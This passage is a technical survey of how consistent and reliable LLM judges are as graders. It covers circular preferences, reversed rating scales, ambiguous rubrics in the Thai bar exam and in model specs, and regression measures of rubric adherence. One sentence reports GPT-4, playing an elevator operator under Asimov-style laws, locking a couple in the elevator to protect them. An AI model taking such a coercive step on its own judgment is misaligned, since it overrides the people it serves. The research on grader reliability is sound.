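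Graders that score one answer at a time can't produce such circles, because comparing one number per answer rules them out, as *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out. Developers use comparisons despite this risk because, according to *Who can we trust?* (2026), earlier research found that they tend to be more stable than absolute scores and closer to human judgments.

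Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) in AlpacaEval, a widely used test that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. They had GPT-4-Turbo compare three models' answers to the same instruction, two at a time, in both orders and at temperature 0. Its verdicts were incompatible with any ranking of the three for 4.0% of instructions when the models clearly differed in ability, and for 8.5% when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, the rate was between 20.9% and 22.9% whichever models were compared. The order in which the answers appeared explained only part of the inconsistency.

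Averaged over all the instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models contained no cycles (cases where it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A). The ranking still changed depending on which model the others were compared with. When Xu and colleagues compared every model with every other and fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the results, the correlation with a public ranking based on human votes rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Rewording the judge's instructions seems to help less, as *ELSPR* (2025) describes an earlier attempt with six prompt templates as having limited success.

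Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, test for ties as well as circles. Let $C(x,y)$ be 1 if the judge prefers $x$ to $y$, −1 if it prefers $y$, and 0 for a tie. Three answers fail the test if either of these holds:

- Circular: $C(x,y)=1$ and $C(y,z)=1$, but $C(z,x) \neq -1$. The judge prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, yet doesn't prefer $x$ to $z$.
- Unequal ties: $C(x,y)=0$ and $C(y,z)=0$, but $C(x,z) \neq 0$. The judge finds $x$ equal to $y$ and $y$ equal to $z$, yet prefers one of $x$ and $z$ to the other.

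With GPT-4o as the judge, 11.7% of sets of four answers contained at least one failure. The rate was 7.2% with Llama-3.1-70B and 32.4% with the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. A set of four contains four triples, so these rates aren't comparable with Xu and colleagues' figures for single triples.

Most of the failures were unequal ties, which aren't obviously mistakes. Three replies to a worried patient might each be slightly warmer than the last. A careful reader could miss the difference between the first and second, and between the second and third, but still notice that the third is warmer than the first. Other ties came from the experiment's standard method, which recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of two answers changed the winner. A judge that was only sensitive to order would then appear to find many answers equal.

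The TrustJudge method instead adds up the judge's probabilities from both orders. Suppose the judge favors A by 60% to 30% when A comes first, and B by 55% to 35% when B comes first, with 10% for a tie each time. The standard method calls this a tie. Adding the probabilities gives A 0.95, B 0.85 and a tie 0.20, so A wins. This change removed about three-quarters of the contradictions, cutting the failure rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o and 1.9% for Llama-3.1-70B. Most of the wrong verdicts stayed wrong, though, and agreement with human-checked verdicts rose only from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama.

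### Scores that contradict choices

A judge can also contradict itself by scoring answer A higher than answer B but choosing B in a direct comparison. Wang, Song and colleagues count a conflict when the higher-scored answer loses or ties the comparison, or when equally scored answers do not tie. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's scores and choices conflicted for 28.0% of pairs and Llama-3.1-70B's for 23.3%.

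This definition is strict. If two good answers both deserve a 4 but one is slightly better, a judge that gives both a 4 and then picks the better one has made no mistake. Yagubyan's judges often did this, picking winners between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of ten. A finer scale should remove such cases. When Wang, Song and colleagues used a 100-point scale and averaged over the judge's probabilities, conflicts fell to 14.9% for Llama but only to 22.6% for GPT-4o. Some of the remaining conflicts may be the reverse case, in which the finer scores differ slightly but the comparison is a tie.

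Finer scales also reveal real errors. In the tests by Girrbach and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge tied 42.5% of pairs on a five-point scale and put 7.4% in the opposite order from GPT-4, whose preferences served as the reference. On a ten-point scale, it tied 27.1% but put 11.7% in the opposite order.

### Turning the scale upside down

The number 5 has no meaning on a rating scale until someone attaches a description to it. A grader that rates by the descriptions should give the same assessment whether 5 or 1 stands for "excellent". Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this on seven judges at temperature 0:

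1. The judge scores each answer on the ordinary scale, where 5 is excellent and 1 is very poor.
2. It scores the same answers with the same criteria on a reversed scale, where 1 is excellent and 5 is very poor.
3. The researchers subtract each reversed score from 6, which turns a 1 back into a 5 and a 2 into a 4. On a ten-point scale, they subtract from 11.
4. They count how often the converted score exactly matches the ordinary one. This share is $A_{\text{flip}}$.
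5. The judge scores everything on the ordinary scale once more, and the researchers count how often it matches its own first score. This share is $A_{\text{floor}}$.
6. The effect of the reversal is the difference:

$$\Delta = A_{\text{floor}} - A_{\text{flip}}$$

For example, a judge that follows the descriptions might give a reply about chest pain a 4 on the ordinary scale and a 2 on the reversed one, which converts to 4. A judge that tends to write "4" regardless of the descriptions would write it both times, and its reversed score would convert to 2.

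Step 5 matters because judges contradict themselves even when nothing changes. Two judges that scored 1,600 summaries in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, had almost the same agreement after the reversal:

| Judge | Agreement on a repeat run | Agreement after reversal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 |
| gpt-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 |

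(Kim and colleagues report 0.042 for gpt-5.4, while subtracting the rounded figures gives 0.043.) Gemma almost always gives the same scores on repeat runs, so the reversal must account for most of the disagreement between its scores. gpt-5.4's scores would have disagreed nearly as often without the reversal. A developer who tested only repeat runs would have chosen Gemma because its scores are more repeatable, even though they depend more than gpt-5.4's on which number means "excellent".

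Kim and colleagues ran the seven judges on five benchmarks, and the difference exceeded 0.02 in 30 of the 35 combinations. They chose 0.02 as a rough allowance for ordinary noise, not as a test of statistical significance. In 25 of those 30 combinations, the confidence interval for the difference also lay entirely above zero. Gemma had the largest difference, 0.333, on a benchmark with a ten-point scale. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did worse than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

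A reversed scale is unusual, and a person might make mistakes with it too. Developers who always use the ordinary scale will never see this exact error. But rubrics with negative points pose a similar problem, because marking a negative criterion "true" lowers the answer's score. A judge that associates high marks with good answers could plausibly make a similar mistake there.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues suggest scoring each answer in both directions and averaging the ordinary score with the converted one, which doubles the number of calls to the judge. Agreement with human ratings improved slightly in 13 of 14 combinations of judge and benchmark. However, averaging any two noisy scores tends to help, so the researchers also compared their method with averaging two ordinary scores and with averaging two reversed ones. Mixing the directions did not clearly beat both alternatives in any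 of 20 combinations.

Averaging could fail if a judge ignored the descriptions completely. The judge would write the same number $s$ on both scales, and its average would be $(s + 6 - s)/2 = 3$ for every answer. This would remove the effect of the scale's direction, but also any difference between the ratings of different answers.

### Wording, scales and models

Rewording the instructions can change verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan wrote two equivalent prompts and tried them on ten questions with both judges, running each 20 times. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 pairs of question and judge.

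Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, reached a more favorable conclusion with ten newer models. They combined each model with three levels of prompt detail and four rating scales, and had all 120 combinations rate more than 500 sentences for sentiment and more than 500 for toxicity. On a scale from 1 to 7, a combination's average rating differed from the human average by 0.11 points. In a separate task, models judged whether answers to 600 very hard exam questions were correct, with the right answer given in the prompt. They were accurate 96.5% of the time, and 429 of the 600 answers got the same verdict from every model, prompt and setting. Limiting how much the models could reason did not affect their accuracy.

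These are good results from better models than most of the work above used, but the tasks were also easier. Recognizing an angry sentence, or checking an answer against the correct one, requires less judgment than choosing between two good replies to a patient. Errors can also cancel in the 0.11 figure, because a judge that rates half the sentences too high and half too low can match the human average exactly. The average error on individual sentences was 0.37 points for sentiment, and it exceeded 0.5 in 83% of the combinations that rated toxicity. In 553 of the 600 exam-question cases, the "correct" verdict was the judges' own near-unanimous vote, so the accuracy figure partly measures agreement among the judges.

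Some design choices still made a large difference. Changing only the rating scale moved toxicity ratings by up to 0.93 points. Most of this effect came from a scale running from −3 to 3, perhaps because the judges treated zero as "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic". Without that scale, the average effect was 0.07 points.

Longer prompts made judges stricter without making them more accurate. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81.3% of its errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. A judge that makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts would accept about 17 wrong answers and reject 4 right ones with the shortest prompt, and accept 11 and reject 10 with the longest. A policy trained with the longest prompt would therefore be rewarded for fewer wrong answers, although the total number of errors would barely change.

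Verdicts were far less stable on the 47 exam answers that most divided the judges. Switching to a different model changed the verdict on 36.5% of them, compared with 4.1% of all 600 answers, and changing the prompt's level of detail changed it on 17.5%, compared with 2.5%. As with repeat runs and order swaps, graders are less consistent on close answers than on clear ones. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend averaging over two or three models, which reduced the average deviation in their rating tasks by more than a third.

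### What repeatability is good for

How repeatable verdicts need to be depends on how the developer uses them. A single verdict that would change on a second run is a poor basis for deciding whether a patient sees an answer, or which of eight similar answers a policy should imitate. Random changes matter less when the developer only wants to know which of two models is better over a thousand questions, because they mostly cancel out, as they did in Xu and colleagues' rankings.

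Experiments on graders also need repeat ratings of the same answer. When a developer edits an answer and its rating changes, the edit may have caused the change, or the rating might have changed anyway. Only repeat runs on the unedited answer can show how often ratings change without an edit, so Kim and colleagues subtract the disagreement between the judge's repeat ratings.

A grader that gives every answer a 4 is perfectly repeatable, so repeatability doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Real judges have less obvious faults that repetition can't reveal. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers from lists of claims, so the correct verdict on every criterion was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then checked each answer against ten criteria. It credited answers with 10.4% of the claims they didn't contain and missed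 only 0.1% of those they did. A majority vote over repeat runs would correct a wrongly credited claim only if the judge credited it in a minority of runs.

Statistics borrowed from educational testing have the same problem. KR-20, a common measure of a test's reliability, reflects how well the test's items agree in ranking the people who take it, and it can be calculated without knowing the correct answers. Zhu calculated a KR-20 of 0.5223 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. The values were nearly identical even though Haiku was wrong on 4.7% of criteria, because KR-20 mostly reflected how varied the answers were.

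As Zhu argues, agreement between repeat runs of the same prompt measures only the randomness in how the model samples its words. To learn about the judge itself, a developer has to vary the wording of the prompt or compare the verdicts with correct ones. Comparing Haiku's verdicts with correct ones showed that five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five.

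## When the stated criteria leave the rating open

Most criteria, unlike those in Zhu's experiment, don't have a correct verdict fixed in advance. Two careful graders may apply the same criterion to the same answer and reach different verdicts without either making a mistake, because the wording allows both. Rerunning each grader won't necessarily reveal the ambiguity, since it may interpret the criterion the same way every time.

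The chest-pain rubric can illustrate four ways in which this happens:

- Vagueness: a word has borderline cases. "Urges an emergency call" clearly covers "call an ambulance now", but it may or may not cover "it might be worth ringing someone if this gets worse".
- Silence: the criteria contain nothing about a case that turns up. An answer might explain two real causes of chest pain and one invented one, and "explains possible causes" doesn't specify what the invention costs.
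- Conflict: an answer can't satisfy two criteria at once. If a developer added a limit of two sentences, few answers could meet it and still explain the causes properly.
- Unwritten convention: the people who use a criterion share an understanding of it that the text doesn't contain. Physicians might not count "this sounds like a heart attack" as asserting a certain diagnosis, though a literal reader might.

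If the criteria are vague or don't address a case, more precise wording can fix them. If they conflict, someone has to decide which takes priority. If the rating depends on an unwritten convention, someone has to identify that convention before anyone can write it down.

### An essay with a missing citation

Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, found a clear case of silence in the Thai bar examination. Three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council, called A, B and C in the study, graded 15 essays, five on each of three questions. So did 26 language models. Every grader had the question, the official model answer, the essay and the Bar Council's grading regulation, which combines two judgments into a score out of ten:

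| Reasoning | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable | 0–1 | 0 |
| Somewhat acceptable | 2–5 | 1–2 |
| Acceptable | 5–6 | – |
| Good | 7–8 | 2–4 |
| Very good | 9–10 | – |

The model answer shows whether a final answer is right. Nothing in the regulation explains what makes reasoning "good" or "unusable".

One question concerned a company that had replaced its directors and registered the change. Before the official gazette published the change, two former directors bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. According to the model answer, the seller could demand payment from the company because Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith. One candidate reached the same conclusion and argued that outsiders couldn't have known about the change, but never named Section 1023/1.

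Examiner A gave this essay 1 out of 10 because it left out the decisive provision. B gave it 7, noting that the provision was implicit but not named, and C gave it 8. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6. A, B and all three models noted the missing provision but disagreed about which band an essay with that gap belongs in. The regulation has no rule for a correct answer that omits the decisive provision.

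Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. On the other two questions, the examiners' alpha and the three models' alpha were both 0.75. On the refrigerator question, the models' alpha was 0.68 and the examiners' was −0.34. Three essays on that question reached the right answer without the citation, and leaving them out raised the examiners' alpha to 0.73 on the remaining 12.

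On those three essays, A averaged 1.3, B 6.7 and C 7.2. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5, three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9, and GPT-5.4 Nano averaged 2.3. Even Nano gave one of the essays 5.5, so no model consistently graded like A. Akarajaradwong and colleagues describe the 22 as converging on the reading of B and C, which slightly overstates the agreement, since only 16 of them averaged between 6 and 8, the range of B's and C's scores.

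The study is small, and the split comes from one strict examiner and three essays. Examiner A gave one of the three a 2, which is outside the band for unusable reasoning. The graders also disagreed on some facts. Claude credited a second essay with relying on Section 1023/1, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro found no explicit mention of it. The researchers also chose not to let the examiners discuss sample essays before grading. A short discussion might have ended the disagreement, but only by adding a rule that the regulation lacks.

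### Choosing the correct label

Developers usually test a judge by comparing its scores with human ones. Claude's 5.5 for the refrigerator essay is 4.5 points too high if A's score is the correct label, and 2.5 points too low if C's is. The three examiners' scores average 5.33. All three models look nearly perfect against that average, but it falls in the "acceptable" band, which no examiner chose for this essay.

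A developer who picks the judge that agrees most with the panel will tend to discard any judge that reads the regulation as A does. This may be sensible, since most of the panel disagreed with A, but the developer is choosing between readings, not measuring accuracy. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest testing judges against each legitimate reading separately and reporting which readings they cover.

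Agreement among models also doesn't show that the text settles the question. When the researchers withheld the regulation, the three models' alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.57, still above the 0.36 of the examiners, who had the regulation. Much of the models' agreement must therefore have another source, such as the model answer or habits they share. When the researchers withheld only the model answer, alpha fell to 0.47.

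Some scores are wrong even when the criteria leave the exact rating open. The regulation rules out a 7 for an essay with the wrong conclusion, however elegant its reasoning. A grader that treats the missing citation as minor in one essay and decisive in the next is also at fault unless it can point to a relevant difference, as a court would have to under Horty's reason model. Where the text allows more than one reading, developers can at least require a grader to pick one and keep to it.

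### Conflict in a published specification

Some developers publish long documents about how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a punchy paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Helping the user as asked conflicts with giving the board accurate information.

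Five OpenAI models answered samples of these requests. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then read the whole Model Spec and classified each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.42, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement may be random variation between runs, but Zhang, Sleight and colleagues trace much of it to different interpretations of the principles and their wording. Because they designed the requests to provoke conflict, agreement on everyday requests is probably higher.

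The way a developer combines such verdicts can greatly change the result. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time when a failure required a majority of the judges, and 49.4% of the time when one judge's objection was enough.

Sometimes the judges passed several answers that took very different approaches, and the Model Spec gave no basis for ranking them. Reward models have to rank such answers anyway. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes how conflicting or incomplete principles leave annotators and training algorithms with substantial discretion over the ranking. A policy trained on those rankings learns these discretionary choices, which the written principles don't record.

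### What human raters know and the text omits

A close reader can find the gap in the Thai regulation, but conventions are harder to spot because the text looks complete. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared automatic judges with human raters on seven public benchmarks. Three of the judges were inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Another, Jev, is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation.

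These four judges fell furthest short on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, and the judges received the same descriptions of the levels. Their results on two of the traits were very different:

| | Cohesion | Grammar |
|---|---|---|
| What separates the levels | Organization and visible devices, such as transitional words | Errors "throughout", "many", "some", "minimal", "few or no" |
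| Judges' exact matches with the human label | 36–45% | 0.4–19% |
| One human rater's exact matches with the other | 45% | 50% |
| Judges' average distance below the label, in levels | 0.5–0.6 | 1.0–2.0 |

A reader can look for transitional words, but can't judge what counts as "many errors" without knowing how many errors such students usually make. The raters may have learned this in training. Both raters put one essay at level 2 for grammar, while all four judges put it at level 1. Gemini explained that nearly every clause contained errors, which is a fair reading of "errors throughout".

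The judges also agreed best with human labels on another visible feature, the amount of detail in a chatbot's reply. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same description of an "engaging" reply for two collections of conversations, but different raters seem to have interpreted it differently. The judges scored replies 0.7 to 1.0 levels lower than the raters did on one collection and at most 0.3 levels lower on the other, perhaps because raters compared each reply with others in the same collection.

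Other rater habits look less like expertise. In 18 cases, raters had to decide whether a chatbot had made good use of a supplied fact, but the record contained none. The raters marked the criterion as met in all 18, and Jev marked it as unmet in 16. In another collection, two of three raters rated an answer "entirely accurate" even though it claimed that an SD card needs no power supply. The judges chose "partially accurate", and the three that write explanations identified the false claim. Here the literal reading seems better than the human label, so a developer may not want a grader to copy every rater habit.

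Jev put the learner essays in roughly the right order but too low on the scale. Raising all its scores by one level increased its exact matches across the six traits from 13% to 50%, close to a human rater's 51%. Such a constant shift does no harm in GRPO. But OpenAI's judge put 192 of the 258 essays at level 1 for grammar, a level that human raters gave only once in 516 ratings. With such scores, a policy's answers would often tie at the bottom, and the policy would learn nothing from those ties.

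Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory because they inferred the conventions from the judges' errors and ran no experiment that changed the wording. They list several other possible explanations, including that the judges apply every criterion too literally, share assumptions from similar training data, or are biased against awarding top levels. Language models also tend to penalize small errors that people overlook in essays. On ELLIPSE, the criterion described level 5 as "native-like facility", which may have prompted a comparison with native writers.

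A second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, doesn't fit the conventions account. It received the same descriptions and no sample essays, yet when queried in one way it matched the ELLIPSE labels 51.0% of the time, against 51.4% for a human rater. It was also most accurate on syntax rather than cohesion. Rao and Callison-Burch can't explain this result. They propose having untrained people score the essays using the descriptions. If those people also score the essays too low, the descriptions probably lack something that the trained raters knew. If they score like the raters, the problem is more likely in the judges.

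### Fixing the reading or rewriting the rule

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, took two of the law's remedies for unclear rules and adapted them for graders. They measured disagreement by the entropy of the verdicts:

$$D = -\sum_y P(y)\log_2 P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of graders that return verdict $y$. For yes-or-no verdicts, $D$ is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the graders split evenly. Five graders who split four to one have a $D$ of 0.72.

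In one study, researchers turned 56 principles from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models into rules and had five open models judge whether real chatbot replies followed them. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed about more than half of the replies. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed about more than 85%.

Their first remedy leaves the rule unchanged and gives every grader the same instruction for interpreting it. They wrote 12 instructions based on legal practice, such as to read the rule narrowly and stay close to the text, or to read it broadly in light of its purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly so, when they had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over the rule about making few assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about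 humanity's benefit.

This remedy makes the graders more consistent without showing which reading is right. The narrow and broad instructions produced opposite verdicts on some replies, and a developer could impose either. With no instruction, the models usually leaned toward the broad reading. He and colleagues give an example of what a broad reading can lead to. GPT-4 was playing an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws against letting humans come to harm, and it locked a couple in the elevator to protect them from an epidemic outside.

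The second remedy rewrites the rule. One model judged replies under each of the 12 instructions in turn, which simulated 12 interpreters. A smaller model proposed ten new wordings at a time, and the researchers kept the one with the least disagreement, repeating this until the gains became negligible. In another version, they used GRPO to train the smaller model to write rules that produced agreement while changing few characters. Disagreement on 5,000 new conversations fell sharply for all five rules they tried:

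| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
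| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

(The table shortens the rules.) Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning for these revisions, but the first revision looks substantial. A cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so it fails the original rule on a literal reading, but it easily passes the new one. Graders may agree more because the new rule is easier to satisfy. Limiting the number of changed characters doesn't prevent such changes in meaning, since adding or removing "not" changes only a few characters.

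He and colleagues acknowledge that lower disagreement doesn't guarantee that a rule means what its author intended. Their test of the rewritten rules used a single model in 12 roles, so it doesn't show that different models would agree on them.

### What more detail can and can't do

Perhaps developers should keep adding detail until the criteria leave nothing open. One more sentence in the Thai regulation could have settled how to score the refrigerator essays, for example by giving 5 or 6 points to an answer that explains the decisive provision without naming it. A grammar scale based on errors per hundred words would rely much less on a rater's sense of what is normal.

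Adding detail to the criteria creates new problems of interpretation. Someone has to decide what counts as explaining a provision, or whether a mistake is one error or two. Longer lists of principles also create more opportunities for conflict, because ten principles form 45 pairs and fifty form 1,225. The Model Spec is far longer than a typical rubric, and judges applying it still disagreed often.

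A more detailed criterion can also make graders agree on the wrong verdict. Suppose a developer replaces "gets the user urgent help" with "tells the user to dial the emergency number". Graders will now rarely disagree. Then a user writes from a hospital waiting room that his chest pain has suddenly got worse. The best answer tells him to alert a nurse immediately, but every grader that follows the new criterion will fail it. Under the original wording, a sensible grader could have passed it, even though the developer never thought of hospitals.

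Legislators face the same trade-off and often use broad language to cover circumstances they can't foresee. As He and colleagues point out, broad language is safer where institutions such as appeal courts can correct bad interpretations, and AI training usually has nothing comparable. A rubric for one question can be more detailed because its author knows who is asking and why. A standard for thousands of questions needs either looser wording and some review of how graders apply it, or precise wording and a way to find the cases it handles badly.

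Letting graders report that a criterion doesn't settle the case would help with both, but they may not use the option. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, judges could answer "cannot assess" on the two benchmarks of yes-or-no criteria, and none ever did. Their instructions told them to use that answer rarely and tied it to missing evidence, so a better-worded option might work. Until then, a developer can find open cases by having several models grade the same answer, or one model grade it under narrow and broad instructions, and asking a person to review the criteria on which the verdicts differ.

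## Whether the overall rating follows from the scores on each criterion

Some developers compute the overall rating from the criterion scores with a fixed formula. Others ask the grader for a score on each criterion and then for a separate overall verdict, which need not agree with the scores even when the grader interprets every criterion as its author intended. For example, a grader could score one answer about chest pain higher for accuracy, completeness and tone, and still rate the other answer higher overall.

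An overall rating must be derived from its stated grounds, and one that doesn't follow from the scores on each criterion fails that requirement. Because the scores and the rating are both numbers, ordinary statistics can measure how closely the rating follows the scores.

### Measuring how much the scores explain

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, call their measure schematic adherence. They fit a weighted sum of the criterion scores to the overall verdicts:

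$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict on answer $i$, $f_{ij}$ is its score on criterion $j$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part the scores leave unexplained. The regression picks the weights $\beta$ that minimize the squared errors, so the weights describe what the grader did and may differ from any it was given. A second regression adds the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores, so it can describe, for example, a grader that ignores clarity when an answer is wrong.

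For each regression, $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the verdicts that the scores explain:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two values. On the same data this is always the second, or a tie, because the longer equation contains the shorter one.

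Take an invented grader that scores answers for urgency and for explanation. It rates four answers to a man with chest pain, and four answers to a student who is revising the causes of chest pain for an exam:

| Urgency | Explanation | Verdict, patient | Verdict, student | Prediction from all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

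A regression on all eight verdicts gives each criterion a weight of 0.5. Its predictions are one point off for four answers, so the squared errors add up to 4. Every verdict is one point from the average of 3, so the squared deviations from the average add up to 8, and $R^2$ is $1 - 4/8 = 0.5$. Adding squares and products of the criterion scores to the regression doesn't raise $R^2$.

A single regression across the questions leaves half of the variance in the overall ratings unexplained, even though each rating followed from the grader's criterion scores. The grader based its overall rating on urgency for the patient's question and on explanation for the student's, as a sensible examiner might. A separate regression for each question would give an $R^2$ of 1.

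### Four judges on Arena-Hard Auto

Feuer and colleagues applied the measure to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from a public chatbot-comparison site. The judge compared each model's answer with one from a baseline model, which was an early GPT-4 in most tests. For each of five criteria (correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style), it gave a short justification and a verdict, chosen from five options ranging from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It then gave an overall verdict on the same scale in the same reply.

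| Judge | Linear $R^2$ | With squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.703 | 0.738 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.518 | 0.554 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.459 | 0.481 | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 0.369–0.376 | 0.394–0.400 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning | 0.260 | 0.292 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 0.068–0.101 | 0.095–0.126 | 87.4–90.5% |

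The ranges cover two sets of answering models. Adding squares and products of the criterion scores explains only two to four percentage points more of the variation in overall ratings, so interactions between pairs of criteria account for little of what the scores leave unexplained. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many popular judges fail to apply rubrics as instructed. These judges are now old. The GPT-3.5-Turbo version dates from January 2024, GPT-4o-mini from July 2024, and the two open models from early 2025.

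Scores on different criteria also tended to rise and fall together. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation averaged over the four judges was above 0.93, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. A correct answer can be dull, so a judge that assessed correctness and style separately should score some answers high on one and low on the other. When this almost never happens, a likely explanation is that the judge formed one general impression and scored every criterion to match.

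Psychologists call this a halo effect. Rao and Callison-Burch trace evidence of it in human ratings to Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. To avoid it, they mainly asked their judges about one criterion at a time. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in LLM judges, which often confuse qualities such as fluency and relevance.

But scores on different criteria can also correlate because answers that are good on one criterion tend to be good on the others. The models in this test ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers are probably bad on every criterion. Feuer and colleagues don't say whether they ranked individual answers or whole models. If they ranked models, correlations near 1 are unsurprising and are weak evidence of how a judge scores any single answer.

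### Reasons to doubt the lowest figures

Judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion should count "for this particular task and knowledge domain" before giving the overall verdict. A judge that did this would look inconsistent in a single regression on all 500 questions, as the invented grader did. Feuer and colleagues define a version of the regression that fits separate weights to each cluster of similar questions, but they report no results from it.

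How much could changing weights explain? In the invented example the two criteria were uncorrelated. If their correlation is $r$ and the grader goes by one criterion for half of the questions and by the other for the rest, the unexplained share is

$$\frac{1 - r}{2}$$

This is 50% when $r$ is 0 but only 3.5% when $r$ is 0.93. When two criteria nearly always get the same score, it hardly matters which one the grader weights more heavily. So changes in weight can't account for much of the unexplained variance if the correlations above 0.93 hold for individual answers, but they could account for a good deal more if those correlations hold only for whole models.

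The same calculation makes the DeepSeek result look odd. If one impression determined all five scores, it should have determined the overall verdict too, and $R^2$ should have been high. Instead, DeepSeek's verdicts were almost unrelated to the scores it had just written. A halo effect can't explain that, but random variation in the final verdict or a fault in how the software read the replies could.

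When the software couldn't find a verdict in a reply, it recorded a tie. On the first set of models, this happened for 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's criterion verdicts, 5.2% of QwQ's and 13.5% of DeepSeek's. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts on safety were especially likely to be unreadable (33.1%), often because it had written "N/A". If a judge's overall verdicts followed its scores perfectly and averaged out to a tie, replacing 15% of them with ties would still leave $R^2$ at about 0.85, so failures at these rates wouldn't explain a much lower value. However, the published rates cover only the five criteria, and the overall verdicts may have been unreadable more often.

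*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this on current graders. In the study, 21 judges, including the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, chose the better answer in 50,013 pairs. In separate calls, each judge compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, factual accuracy and warmth. The researchers asked about each attribute with the answers in both orders and discarded any comparison whose result changed with the order. They then fitted weights that predict each judge's choices from its own attribute comparisons. They left out two small judges that mostly chose whichever answer came second.

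The weights predicted an average of 82.2% of choices for the remaining 19 judges, ranging from 71.8% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to 87.0% for Gemma-4-31B. They predicted 82.4% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, the judge with the worst adherence in the earlier study. If each answer won equally often, guessing would get about half of the choices right, and 82.4% accuracy would correspond to a correlation of about 0.65 between predicted and actual choices, or an $R^2$ of roughly 42%. That is far above the roughly 10% Feuer and colleagues found for the same model without reasoning.

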